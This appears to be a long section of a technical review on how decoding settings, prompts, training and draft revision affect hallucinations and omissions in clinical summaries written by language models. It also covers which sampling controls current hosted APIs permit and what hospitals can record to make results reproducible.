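Contrastive decoding has been studied more in radiology, for models that write a report directly from a chest X-ray. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used a separate classifier to estimate the probability of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. Its decoder adds the likely findings to the prompt, blends the model's predictions with and without them, then adjusts the scores of words for those findings according to the classifier's confidence. On 2,461 X-ray studies, a score for agreement with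 the radiologist's findings rose from 16.23 to 19.01 out of 100, and generation took about 1.45 times as long as with greedy decoding. *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) contrasted each X-ray with a copy that had the relevant region masked. It also had the model write eight parts of the report separately, after extra training for each part. Separate writing raised a similar score from 24.06 to 27.31, and the contrast added only 0.65, which makes it more plausible that separate prompts accounted for most of the effect with Phi-3 as well. Neither result carries over directly to written records, because the X-ray methods address a model's tendency to neglect the image and rely on familiar phrases, and they depend on a classifier or a region to mask. No classifier can confirm every dose and date in a patient's record, and hiding one note may change little if others repeat the same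 fact.

In *CCD*, Zhang and colleagues also added parts of the written record to the prompt of another model, LLaVA-Med, which was writing reports from single X-rays. Adding the section on earlier scans lowered its agreement with the radiologist's findings from 7.59 to 5.88. The model was not given those scans, so it could not check the comparisons in that section. A discharge summary might go wrong in a similar way if a note refers to a test whose result is not in the model's input.

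*Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Information Extraction* (2024) applies contrastive decoding to finding medical terms and the relations between them in text, a task in which models sometimes list terms that the text does not contain. The method separates finding a term from classifying it during training, then alternates between the two during decoding, depending on the type of token that comes next. It outperformed eight other decoding methods. However, a list of terms is much more constrained than a summary. The method also requires extra training, so a hospital could not simply add it to a model it already runs.

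Tests of context-aware or entropy-based decoding on summaries of patient notes are hard to find, if there are any. *AgenticSum*, a recent system for clinical summaries, reduces hallucinations by checking and revising a draft after the model has written it.

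## Which decoding settings current systems allow

A hospital cannot set the temperature to 0 on several of the newest commercial models, which might otherwise be its first step to reduce random errors in its summaries.

These are hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. The hospital's software sends requests to them through an interface called an API. With open models, by contrast, anyone can download the parameters, or *weights*, and control how the model chooses each word.

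### What the providers accept

In October 2026, Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the latest version of its API. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request that includes any of them now returns an error. On earlier API versions, non-default values cause the same error with Claude 4.7 and all later models. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead. A prompt can change the model's probabilities but not the rule that picks a word from them.

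OpenAI's limits on decoding settings depend on whether the model reasons, meaning it generates working text before its answer. *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A hospital that wants temperature 0 from the GPT-6 family therefore cannot use the strongest model or reasoning. Temperature 0 may not be worth that loss, since moderate changes in temperature have made little difference in most tests. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms the limits for GPT-6 Astra, but its entry for the newer GPT-6.2 models does not mention sampling settings.

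Google lets developers change the temperature of Gemini 3 but strongly recommends the default of 1.0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. Roig also found more endless repetition at temperature 0 on long documents, so the warning is worth taking seriously for long patient records.

Two of Google's smaller models accept decoding settings but ignore them, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach on Google's migration guide. This is riskier than an error message, because a hospital could believe it was running a model at temperature 0 when it was not. A hospital can check by requesting 20 summaries of the same record at temperature 0 and 20 at the default. If both sets vary equally, the setting probably has no effect.

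| Hosted model | Can the user change temperature and top-p? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes, with an older API version |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google advises against changing the temperature |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No, the model ignores them |

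The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which say that the model's text may lack Anthropic's watermark if a request changes the sampling settings. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to *Request and Response*, AWS's guide to using Claude through Amazon.

Where a system's fixed temperature is known, it is usually 1. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who tried 0.1 on GPT-5 nano posted the resulting error message, which listed 1 as the only supported value. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's computed probabilities unchanged, so a fact with a 2% risk of error keeps that risk.

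Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested summaries at three temperatures with models including Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers cannot repeat that test on Claude models from version 4.7 onwards, because Anthropic no longer lets users change the temperature.

### Which strategies need open weights

Reranking is easier to use with a hosted model than other methods that check a summary against its source, because it works on finished summaries. A fixed temperature of 1 may even help, because repeated requests are likely to produce different drafts. However, the hospital pays for every draft, and the quality of the result depends on the scoring program. The version by DeYoung and colleagues would need a small change, because it selects the most probable candidate with the expected finding, and many hosted models do not return probabilities.

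The other methods need access to the model at every token. Beam search and context-aware decoding need the model's next-token probabilities, and contrastive search and DoLa need data from its inner layers. Lookahead, backtracking and PrefixNLI have to intervene while the model is generating text.

A developer might try to imitate some of these methods by sending the model half a summary and asking it to continue from that point. Claude Fable 5.2 does not allow this either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that supplies the beginning of the model's answer returns an error.

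ChatGPT and GPT-4 already lacked beam search in 2023, when Zhang, Press and colleagues wanted to test it. The newest Claude and GPT models no longer offer greedy decoding through their APIs, although a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues describes it as commonly available in standard APIs.

Open weights make beam search possible, but the software that runs the model also has to support it. Software designed to answer many separate requests quickly may not, so a hospital should check before choosing. It should also test the output, because Frisoni and colleagues often got empty texts.

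### Why temperature 0 can give different summaries

Greedy decoding may not always produce the same summary from the same record and prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic" and says a small amount of variation is still possible.

One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

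A language model computes its scores through billions of such additions, which use more digits but have the same problem. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests can affect how the hardware divides up each sum. The same patient's record could therefore get slightly different scores at a busy time of day than at night.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost exactly tied. A long summary offers many chances for that to happen. If one token in 1,000 were close enough to a tie, the chance of at least one in a 400-token summary would be

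$$1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$$

Most ties would probably be between harmless alternatives, such as "her doctors" and "the doctors". But the model generates the rest of the summary based on the token it picked, so the two versions can end up including different facts.

Someone who runs an open model can avoid much of this variation by processing one request at a time on the same hardware, or by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Both usually make the system slower. A hospital using a hosted model has no control over the other requests on the server.

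*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0. The researchers saw little to gain from 0 because several providers did not guarantee identical output at that setting. To check their choice, they ran 192 patient descriptions through eight model configurations at both temperatures.

The 97.5% agreement means that about 38 pairs of diagnoses differed. Half of the descriptions were clear-cut cases of anorexia, which the models diagnosed almost unanimously in the main experiment. If all the disagreements were among the ambiguous cases, about 5% of those diagnoses changed. The researchers did not report running the models twice at temperature 0, so the changes could come from the small amount of sampling at 0.1, rounding or both. Each answer was only the name of a diagnosis, and full summaries would match word for word much less often.

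### Repeatable, probable and faithful

People sometimes choose temperature 0 because they want reliable summaries, but "reliable" can mean several things. A summary is repeatable if the same input produces it again, probable if the model assigns it a high probability compared with other possible summaries, and faithful if the patient's record supports everything in it.

Greedy decoding can produce a probable summary that still misstates the clinical text. In the earlier example, it would write "seven" days of levofloxacin instead of the prescribed five on every run.

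Some programs let the user fix the *seed*, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. This can make a summary repeatable, but the summary can still be improbable. If sampling picks a wrong dose that had only a 2% probability, running the program again with the same seed will normally produce the same wrong dose.

Faithful summaries can vary in wording. One draft might read "levofloxacin for five days" and the next "a five-day course of levofloxacin". A hospital that required identical wording would count this as a failure, although both drafts are correct.

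Repeating a request is still a useful test. If three drafts give the duration as five days and two give it as seven, someone should check the record. But Huang and colleagues found that a confident model often repeats the same false answer, so agreement between drafts is weak evidence that they are right.

### What studies disclose

Bedi and colleagues, Dua and colleagues, and Vasilev and colleagues all report generating clinical summaries with open models at temperature 0. Other researchers can download the same weights and try to repeat the work. Studies of hosted models are harder to repeat, especially if the researchers used a chat website.

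Peters and Chin-Yee collected many of their summaries through chatbot websites to see what ordinary users see. They note that ChatGPT's temperature is widely assumed to be 0.7, but OpenAI had not disclosed it. DeepSeek did not disclose its website's temperature either, although its API documentation gave a default of 1.0.

Models can also become unavailable. Peters and Chin-Yee tested three Claude models in a study published in April 2025, and Anthropic had retired all three from its API by February 2026. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is short for a study that needs hundreds of hours of clinicians' time. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons, and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

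This problem affected the eating disorder study before it was published. The researchers had to rerun two Claude models in February 2026 because the first run had used the wrong temperature. Both models were no longer available by the time the researchers compared temperatures of 0 and 0.1, so the comparison excludes them. The paper is otherwise a good example of disclosure. It lists the model version, temperature and output limit for every configuration, gives the instruction word for word, and states that one of the Mistral models was a "latest" version that could change.

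Default settings can also become unavailable after a model is retired. In the forum thread *Need default temperature/top_p/top_k values for gemini-pro-vision model*, an academic trying to reproduce earlier experiments asks for a retired Google model's defaults because the API no longer provides them. The original researchers could have prevented this by recording the defaults they used.

### What a hospital should record

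A hospital that measures its own error rate needs enough detail to measure it again after an update.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and API version | OpenAI regularly changes the model behind the name "chat-latest", including in October and November 2026. |
| Temperature, top-p and top-k, including defaults | The provider may later change or remove them, and some models ignore them. |
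| Reasoning effort | Anthropic sets it to "high" by default on Claude Fable 5.2 but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5. |
| Maximum output length | Reasoning counts towards the limit on Claude Fable 5.2, so a low limit can stop the model before it writes any of the summary. |
| Full prompt and the record exactly as sent | A change in the prompt can affect errors, and software may have cut a long record to fit. |
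| Number of drafts and the rule for choosing one | Reranking can change the error rate even if the model stays the same. |
| For an open model: the weights file, any compression, the software version and the hardware | Each of these can change the model's scores slightly, and compression can change them more. |

The software around a model can also affect its summaries. In November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare configurations of four models, which add a layer of software designed for clinical questions. When these models search the web, they use a special index of medical sources. A summary could then include a true medical fact that is not in the patient's record, and a reviewer would need to know where it came from.

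The hospital should also keep the summaries, with the same privacy protection as the records. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can generate new summaries with it, but clinicians can still check the old ones against a stricter definition of an error.

Even with all of this recorded, a second run on a model whose random sampling can't be turned off will produce different summaries. The error rate should be similar if the sample is large enough. If 10% of summaries contain an error on average, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 4 and 16 with errors. A rise from 8 to 13 after an update could therefore be chance, and the hospital would need to check several hundred more summaries before attributing the rise to the update.

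## Error rates clinicians have counted, and what else changes them

Two of the most detailed counts of errors in AI-written clinical text come from studies that used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at temperature 0, so random sampling can explain almost none of the errors. Clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in one study and in 42% of the summaries in the other, but the number of errors per document was about the same in both.

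### Notes from primary care consultations

The 1.47% comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose 18 experiments mostly used transcripts of mock consultations. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 82 were fabrications and 56 negated something clinically relevant, often in the plan for the patient's care.

The doctors also found an omission rate of 3.45%, but this is a share of the 49,590 transcript sentences, so it is not comparable to the hallucination rate. The notes averaged about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions each. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% versus 17%), but omissions were so much more common that the doctors counted 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

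No experiment changed the decoding strategy. The preprint by Asgari and colleagues gives one set of values for all of them: temperature 0, top-p 0.95 and a fixed seed. At temperature 0, the top-p value has no effect. The experiments varied the prompt and the workflow, and the error counts changed a great deal. These are the results for four of them, each with 25 notes:

| Experiment | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
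|---|---|---|---|
| 3: prompt with a template for the note | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| 5: model lists the facts, then writes the note | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: model fills in fixed data fields | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: the same, with detailed writing rules | 3 | 0 | 54 |

Having the model list the facts before writing the note produced six times as many hallucinations as the ordinary prompt, and more omissions. The model probably wrote the note from its own list without seeing the transcript again, so it could not recover a fact that was missing from the list or distorted in it.

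Giving the model writing rules helped more. The rules told it to record important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, to keep quantities, and to give each drug's dose, frequency and purpose. In the fixed-field format, a revised prompt with such rules eliminated all 61 major omissions. Experiment 8 used similar rules and also a new template. It had 10 major omissions, down from 24 in Experiment 3, and 1 major hallucination, down from 4, though the drop in hallucinations could be chance. Its prompt also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death", apparently without harm.

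The overall rate of 1.47% depends on this mix of good and bad configurations, and no hospital would use them all together. Experiment 5 produced more than a quarter of the hallucinations. In another experiment, the model revised notes that already contained errors. A third evaluated notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's product.

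### Emergency department summaries

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, GPT-4 summarised one doctor's note from each of 100 visits to a San Francisco hospital, reducing about 800 words to 235. Emergency physicians found unsupported statements in 42 of the 100 summaries, contradicted statements in 10 and omissions in 47. Only 33 summaries had no errors.

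The study sorted GPT-4's 48 unsupported statements by type:

| What GPT-4 added | Number |
|---|---|
| Text to fill a gap left by de-identification | 15 |
| Follow-up with a specialist | 11 |
| Advice on when to return to the emergency department | 7 |
| Plans for the patient's medication | 3 |
| Follow-up with the patient's own doctor | 3 |
| Other instructions for after the visit | 3 |
| Treatment in the emergency department | 3 |
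| A symptom, a diagnosis or the cause of a symptom | 3 |

Of these 48, 27 concern what should happen after the visit. The prompt included an instruction to add nothing that was not in the note. Much of the invented advice was medically appropriate, but it would still mislead a family doctor about what the hospital had arranged.

Without the errors from redacted text, invented follow-up instructions and advice on returning, 47 summaries would have been free of errors instead of 33.

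One physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. Unsupported statements averaged 0.42, omissions 0.67 and contradicted statements 0.70. The highest score, 6, went to a summary that gave the diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. De-identification had removed the diagnosis from the note. Two omissions scored 4, one of a stroke alert raised by the staff and the other of an eye pressure measurement.

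GPT-3.5 received the same notes and prompt, also at temperature 0. It added unsupported statements to 64 summaries and contradicted the note in 36. Omission rates were almost the same, at 50% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4, although GPT-4's summaries were about a third shorter. Changing the model therefore had a large effect on hallucinations, even with the same decoding.

### Stroke treatment reports

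Eminovic and colleagues trained open models on 1,900 German reports of clot removal and had them write radiology impressions for another 100. Radiologists checked the output of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found hallucinations in 23 to 25 of each model's 100 impressions. The article does not state a decoding setting.

About 45% of the hallucinations involved the wrong side and 31% the wrong vessel. Stroke reports mention sides and vessels repeatedly, which the researchers suggest leads models to combine them incorrectly. In these summaries the information was usually in the source, whereas GPT-4 mostly invented details that were not in the emergency notes.

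The study's definition of a hallucination also seems to exclude many errors. The radiologists separately checked the number of passes (attempts to pull out the clot). Across the four models, 82 impressions gave a number that was not completely correct, but the breakdown of hallucinations includes only six errors of this kind. Some of the 82 may have been partly right or impossible to check, because the reports did not always state the number. Even so, a stricter count of unsupported and contradicted statements would probably have found errors in well over a quarter of the impressions.

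### Why the rates differ so much

Converting the rates to errors per document removes most of the gap between the two GPT-4 studies. The table also includes a third GPT-4 count, from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, in which two medical students checked plain-language summaries of 20 hospital stays.

| Study | Model | Document | Published rate | Hallucinations per document |
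|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | Consultation note, about 29 sentences | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 |
| Emergency department study | GPT-4 | Visit summary, about 235 words | 42% of summaries unsupported, 10% contradicted | 0.58 |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | GPT-4, without examples | Patient summary, about 165 words | 0.45 per summary | 0.45 |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Four small trained models | Radiology impression | 23–25% of impressions | 0.29 |

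The close agreement between the GPT-4 studies is partly luck. The consultation notes were the longest of the three but had the fewest errors per document, so GPT-4 made fewer errors per sentence in them. A transcript contains everything the doctor and patient said, including any plan they agreed on, while an emergency note may contain no plan. Without the 15 errors from redacted text, the figure for the emergency summaries would be 0.43.

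Impressions had the fewest hallucinations per document, but they are very short and the definition of hallucination was narrow. They may well have had the highest rate per sentence.

### Counts on newer models

Newer models do not necessarily produce fewer hallucinations. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, from May 2026, clinicians counted 36 hallucinations in summaries by GPT-5 and 29 in summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. The clinicians did not know which model had written which summary.

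The summaries appear to cover the same 20 hospital stays on which GPT-4 had 9 hallucinations in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues. GPT-5 is unlikely to be four times worse than GPT-4. The two studies had different annotators and probably different prompts, and even within the earlier study, only 59% of the hallucinations in the models' summaries were marked by both annotators.

GPT-5 may also have had more errors than Llama because its summaries included more information. Clinicians rated them 4.08 out of 5 for relevance and rated Llama's 3.23. The difference between 36 and 29 could instead be due to chance.

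Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, counted errors in a newsletter that summarises abstracts of clinical trials for doctors. The summaries were generated at a temperature of 0.4, so this is one of the few counts where decoding involved some random sampling. One annotator checked seven details, such as the sample size and the comparison group, in 30 summaries from autumn 2025. Four details were never wrong, two were wrong in one summary each, and the comparison group was wrong in two summaries.

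That is a low rate, but an abstract is short, well organised and usually contains everything its summary needs. The result suggests that mild sampling can produce few errors on an easy source. It does not show whether temperature 0 would have produced fewer.

A better prompt made a large difference here too. An earlier model gave the correct sample size in 44.8% of summaries when asked only to summarise the abstract, and in 85.4% when the prompt listed the details to include. A missing number counted as wrong, so much of the improvement may have come from fewer omissions.

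### Training on cleaner summaries

Doctors' summaries may teach a model to add unsupported facts, so Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether removing those facts from the training examples helps. Their source was the hospital-course section of each record, about 550 words long, and the summaries were the doctors' instructions to patients. Two students found 286 hallucinations in 100 of these summaries and removed or replaced them by hand.

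The researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original 100 examples and another on the cleaned ones. They instead gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt, either original or cleaned. Each version then summarised the same 20 hospital stays.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
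| GPT-4, original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning reduced hallucinations by about 40% in both models without making the summaries noticeably less complete. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples at all, so the cleaned examples mostly removed errors that the original ones had caused. The results are uncertain because the number of errors varied widely between summaries. GPT-4's hallucinations fell from 14 to 8, an improvement the researchers call marginal.

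With cleaner examples, unsupported medical conditions in Llama's summaries fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medication details from 9 to 1, while contradicted statements rose from 3 to 4. Such examples seem to make a model less likely to fill in missing details, but they do not appear to help it read the record more accurately.

The preference-optimisation study found the same pattern in reverse. Training Llama 3.1 8B on doctors' uncleaned summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations. Unsupported statements rose from 21 to 50, while contradicted statements barely changed, from 8 to 7. The trained model's summaries were also more fluent and coherent, so readers might trust them more.

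### Revising or withholding weak passages

A hospital may not be able to train a model, but it can check a draft before anyone uses it. In the preference-optimisation study, a detector marks suspect passages in a draft and the model rewrites them, repeating until the detector finds nothing more or a set limit is reached. One detector, MedCAT, looks for medical concepts in the draft that are missing from the source, and the other is a language model with instructions based on the rules for human annotators.

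| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total | Relevance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the language-model detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| Preference training, no revision | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

When the model revised its draft without a detector, the total number of errors did not fall. The model corrected most of the contradictions but added unsupported statements, perhaps because the prompt also asked it to add important missing facts. With the language-model detector, the total fell 24%, from 29 in the first draft to 22, though a difference of seven errors could be due to chance.

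**Preference training** uses the revisions to change the model itself. The researchers paired each first draft with its revised version and trained the model to make the revised version more probable. The trained model had 15 hallucinations, about half as many as before, and needed no revision step. Only unsupported statements decreased, and there were still eight contradicted statements.

This result is surprising because the training pairs came from MedCAT, which is a poor detector of hallucinations. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested a MedCAT-based detector on model-written summaries, it found about 20% of the hallucinations, and only 3.4% of the passages it marked were real errors. Perhaps the model learned to stay close to the source in general, which it could do even if some of the corrections were wrong.

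*AgenticSum* (February 2026) combines several of these steps. It selects the most important sentences of the record, writes a draft from them, flags weakly supported sentences and rewrites those. In the paper's survey, 23 people compared ordinary drafts with revised ones for three clinical notes. On a scale where 5 means severe hallucination, the ordinary drafts averaged between 3.7 and 4.1 and the revised ones about 2.

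All three drafts in the survey already contained hallucinations, so the apparently large effect suggests that the system can repair a bad summary but doesn't show how often it prevents one. Only four participants listed a basic medical degree, though others with doctorates may also have been physicians. The difference was far smaller on a much larger set of hospital records, where a language model used as a judge gave the system's summaries an average of 1.88 for hallucination, compared with 2.11 for those by Llama 3.2 3B.

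One of the signals *AgenticSum* uses is **attention**, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tested whether attention alone can reveal unsupported sentences. For each new token, their program averages the model's attention weights and adds up those that fall on each sentence of the source. If $\bar a_t(i)$ is the average weight on source token $i$, the token's score is the largest of these sums:

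$$c_t = \max_{S} \sum_{i \in S} \bar a_t(i)$$

Here $S$ is any one sentence of the source. A summary sentence's score is usually the average over its tokens. A low score means that the model did not draw strongly on any single source sentence, which may be a sign that it invented content.

In one study, researchers used greedy decoding to summarise chest X-ray reports and online conversations between doctors and patients. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 38.3% of the statements by the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B lacked full support. The program then withheld the lowest-scoring 20% of statements for a clinician to review, which raised the share with full support among the rest to 72.6%, from 61.7% before.

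Of every 100 statements, the program withheld about 16 that were inadequately supported and four that were adequately supported. The method helped little with the general model Qwen3-8B, raising its share of supported statements from 62% to about 65%. A simpler score, based on how similar each statement was to the closest source sentence, worked as well for HuatuoGPT and better for Qwen3.

Low attention is also unlikely to reveal every kind of error. A summary that puts pneumonia in the wrong lung probably draws heavily on the sentence about the X-ray, so it could get a high score. This method may therefore miss contradictions, which preference training also left in place when it removed additions.

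### Comparing these effects with decoding

The table shows the relative change in hallucinations for each intervention with a usable count. The figures are numbers of hallucinations, except in the first and last rows.

| Change | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, emergency summaries | 64% of summaries | 42% of summaries | −34% |
| Listing facts before writing, consultation notes | 9 | 54 | +500% |
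| Cleaned training examples, Llama 2 | 52 | 31 | −40% |
| Cleaned examples in the prompt, GPT-4 | 14 | 8 | −43% |
| Training on doctors' summaries, Llama 3.1 | 29 | 57 | +97% |
| Revision with a detector, Llama 3.1 | 29 | 22 | −24% |
| Preference training, Llama 3.1 | 29 | 15 | −48% |
| Withholding 20% of statements, HuatuoGPT | 38 per 100 | 22 per 100 | −43% |

By comparison, replacing top-p sampling with greedy decoding in Wan and colleagues' study cut the share of news summaries with errors by 59% on CNN/Daily Mail and 19% on XSum. At first sight, decoding matters about as much as improving the training examples or checking the draft.

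The comparison is rough, mainly because the studies had different starting points. Wan and colleagues got their 59% benefit by giving up heavy random sampling. Asgari and colleagues and the emergency department researchers had already set the temperature to 0, so they counted the errors that remain without such sampling. Better prompts and models still reduced those errors.

The documents and units also differ. The news figures are shares of summaries with any error, while most of the clinical figures are counts of individual errors. If a method removes one of the three errors in every summary, the count falls by a third but the share of summaries with an error does not change. Most of the clinical counts come from only 20 or 25 documents per version, so true reductions of 20% and 60% could easily produce the same result.

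### Fewer hallucinations, more omissions

A model can avoid hallucinations by leaving things out, as the method by Yan and colleagues shows most clearly. When the program withholds 60% of the statements instead of 20%, the share with full support rises to 80.4%, but the summary also loses almost half of the good statements. In a fully automatic system, no clinician would review the withheld text and restore them.

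The stroke reports show a similar difference between models. Gemma gave a number of passes in 56 of 100 impressions, and 33 of those numbers were not completely correct. Mistral gave a number in only 38 impressions, and 9 were not completely correct. Counting only wrong numbers would favour Mistral but ignore the 62 impressions in which it gave none. In this case Mistral still did better, because it also gave more correct numbers, 29 compared with 23.

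Revision may involve a milder trade-off. Among the four revised or retrained versions of Llama 3.1, those with fewer hallucinations were also rated less relevant, from 4.20 for the version with 31 hallucinations to 3.90 for the one with 15. But all four were rated more relevant than the first draft, so a hospital that started from ordinary drafts would have reduced hallucinations and improved relevance.

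Changing the prompt can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the Experiment 8 prompt produced fewer omissions than the company's original prompt but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. That may be an improvement if the omissions it prevented were serious, so the doctors' severity ratings matter as much as the totals.

Summaries can have fewer hallucinations without missing more key facts. GPT-4's summaries were longer than Llama 2's, with fewer hallucinations and fewer missing key facts. Cleaning the training examples barely changed the number of missing facts.

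Omissions may now be the more noticeable weakness in practice. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in April 2025. In each pair, a physician had written one summary and a model built into the record system had written the other. Eight clinicians, who didn't know which was which, rated the model's summaries about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Each summary had two reviewers, and both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.
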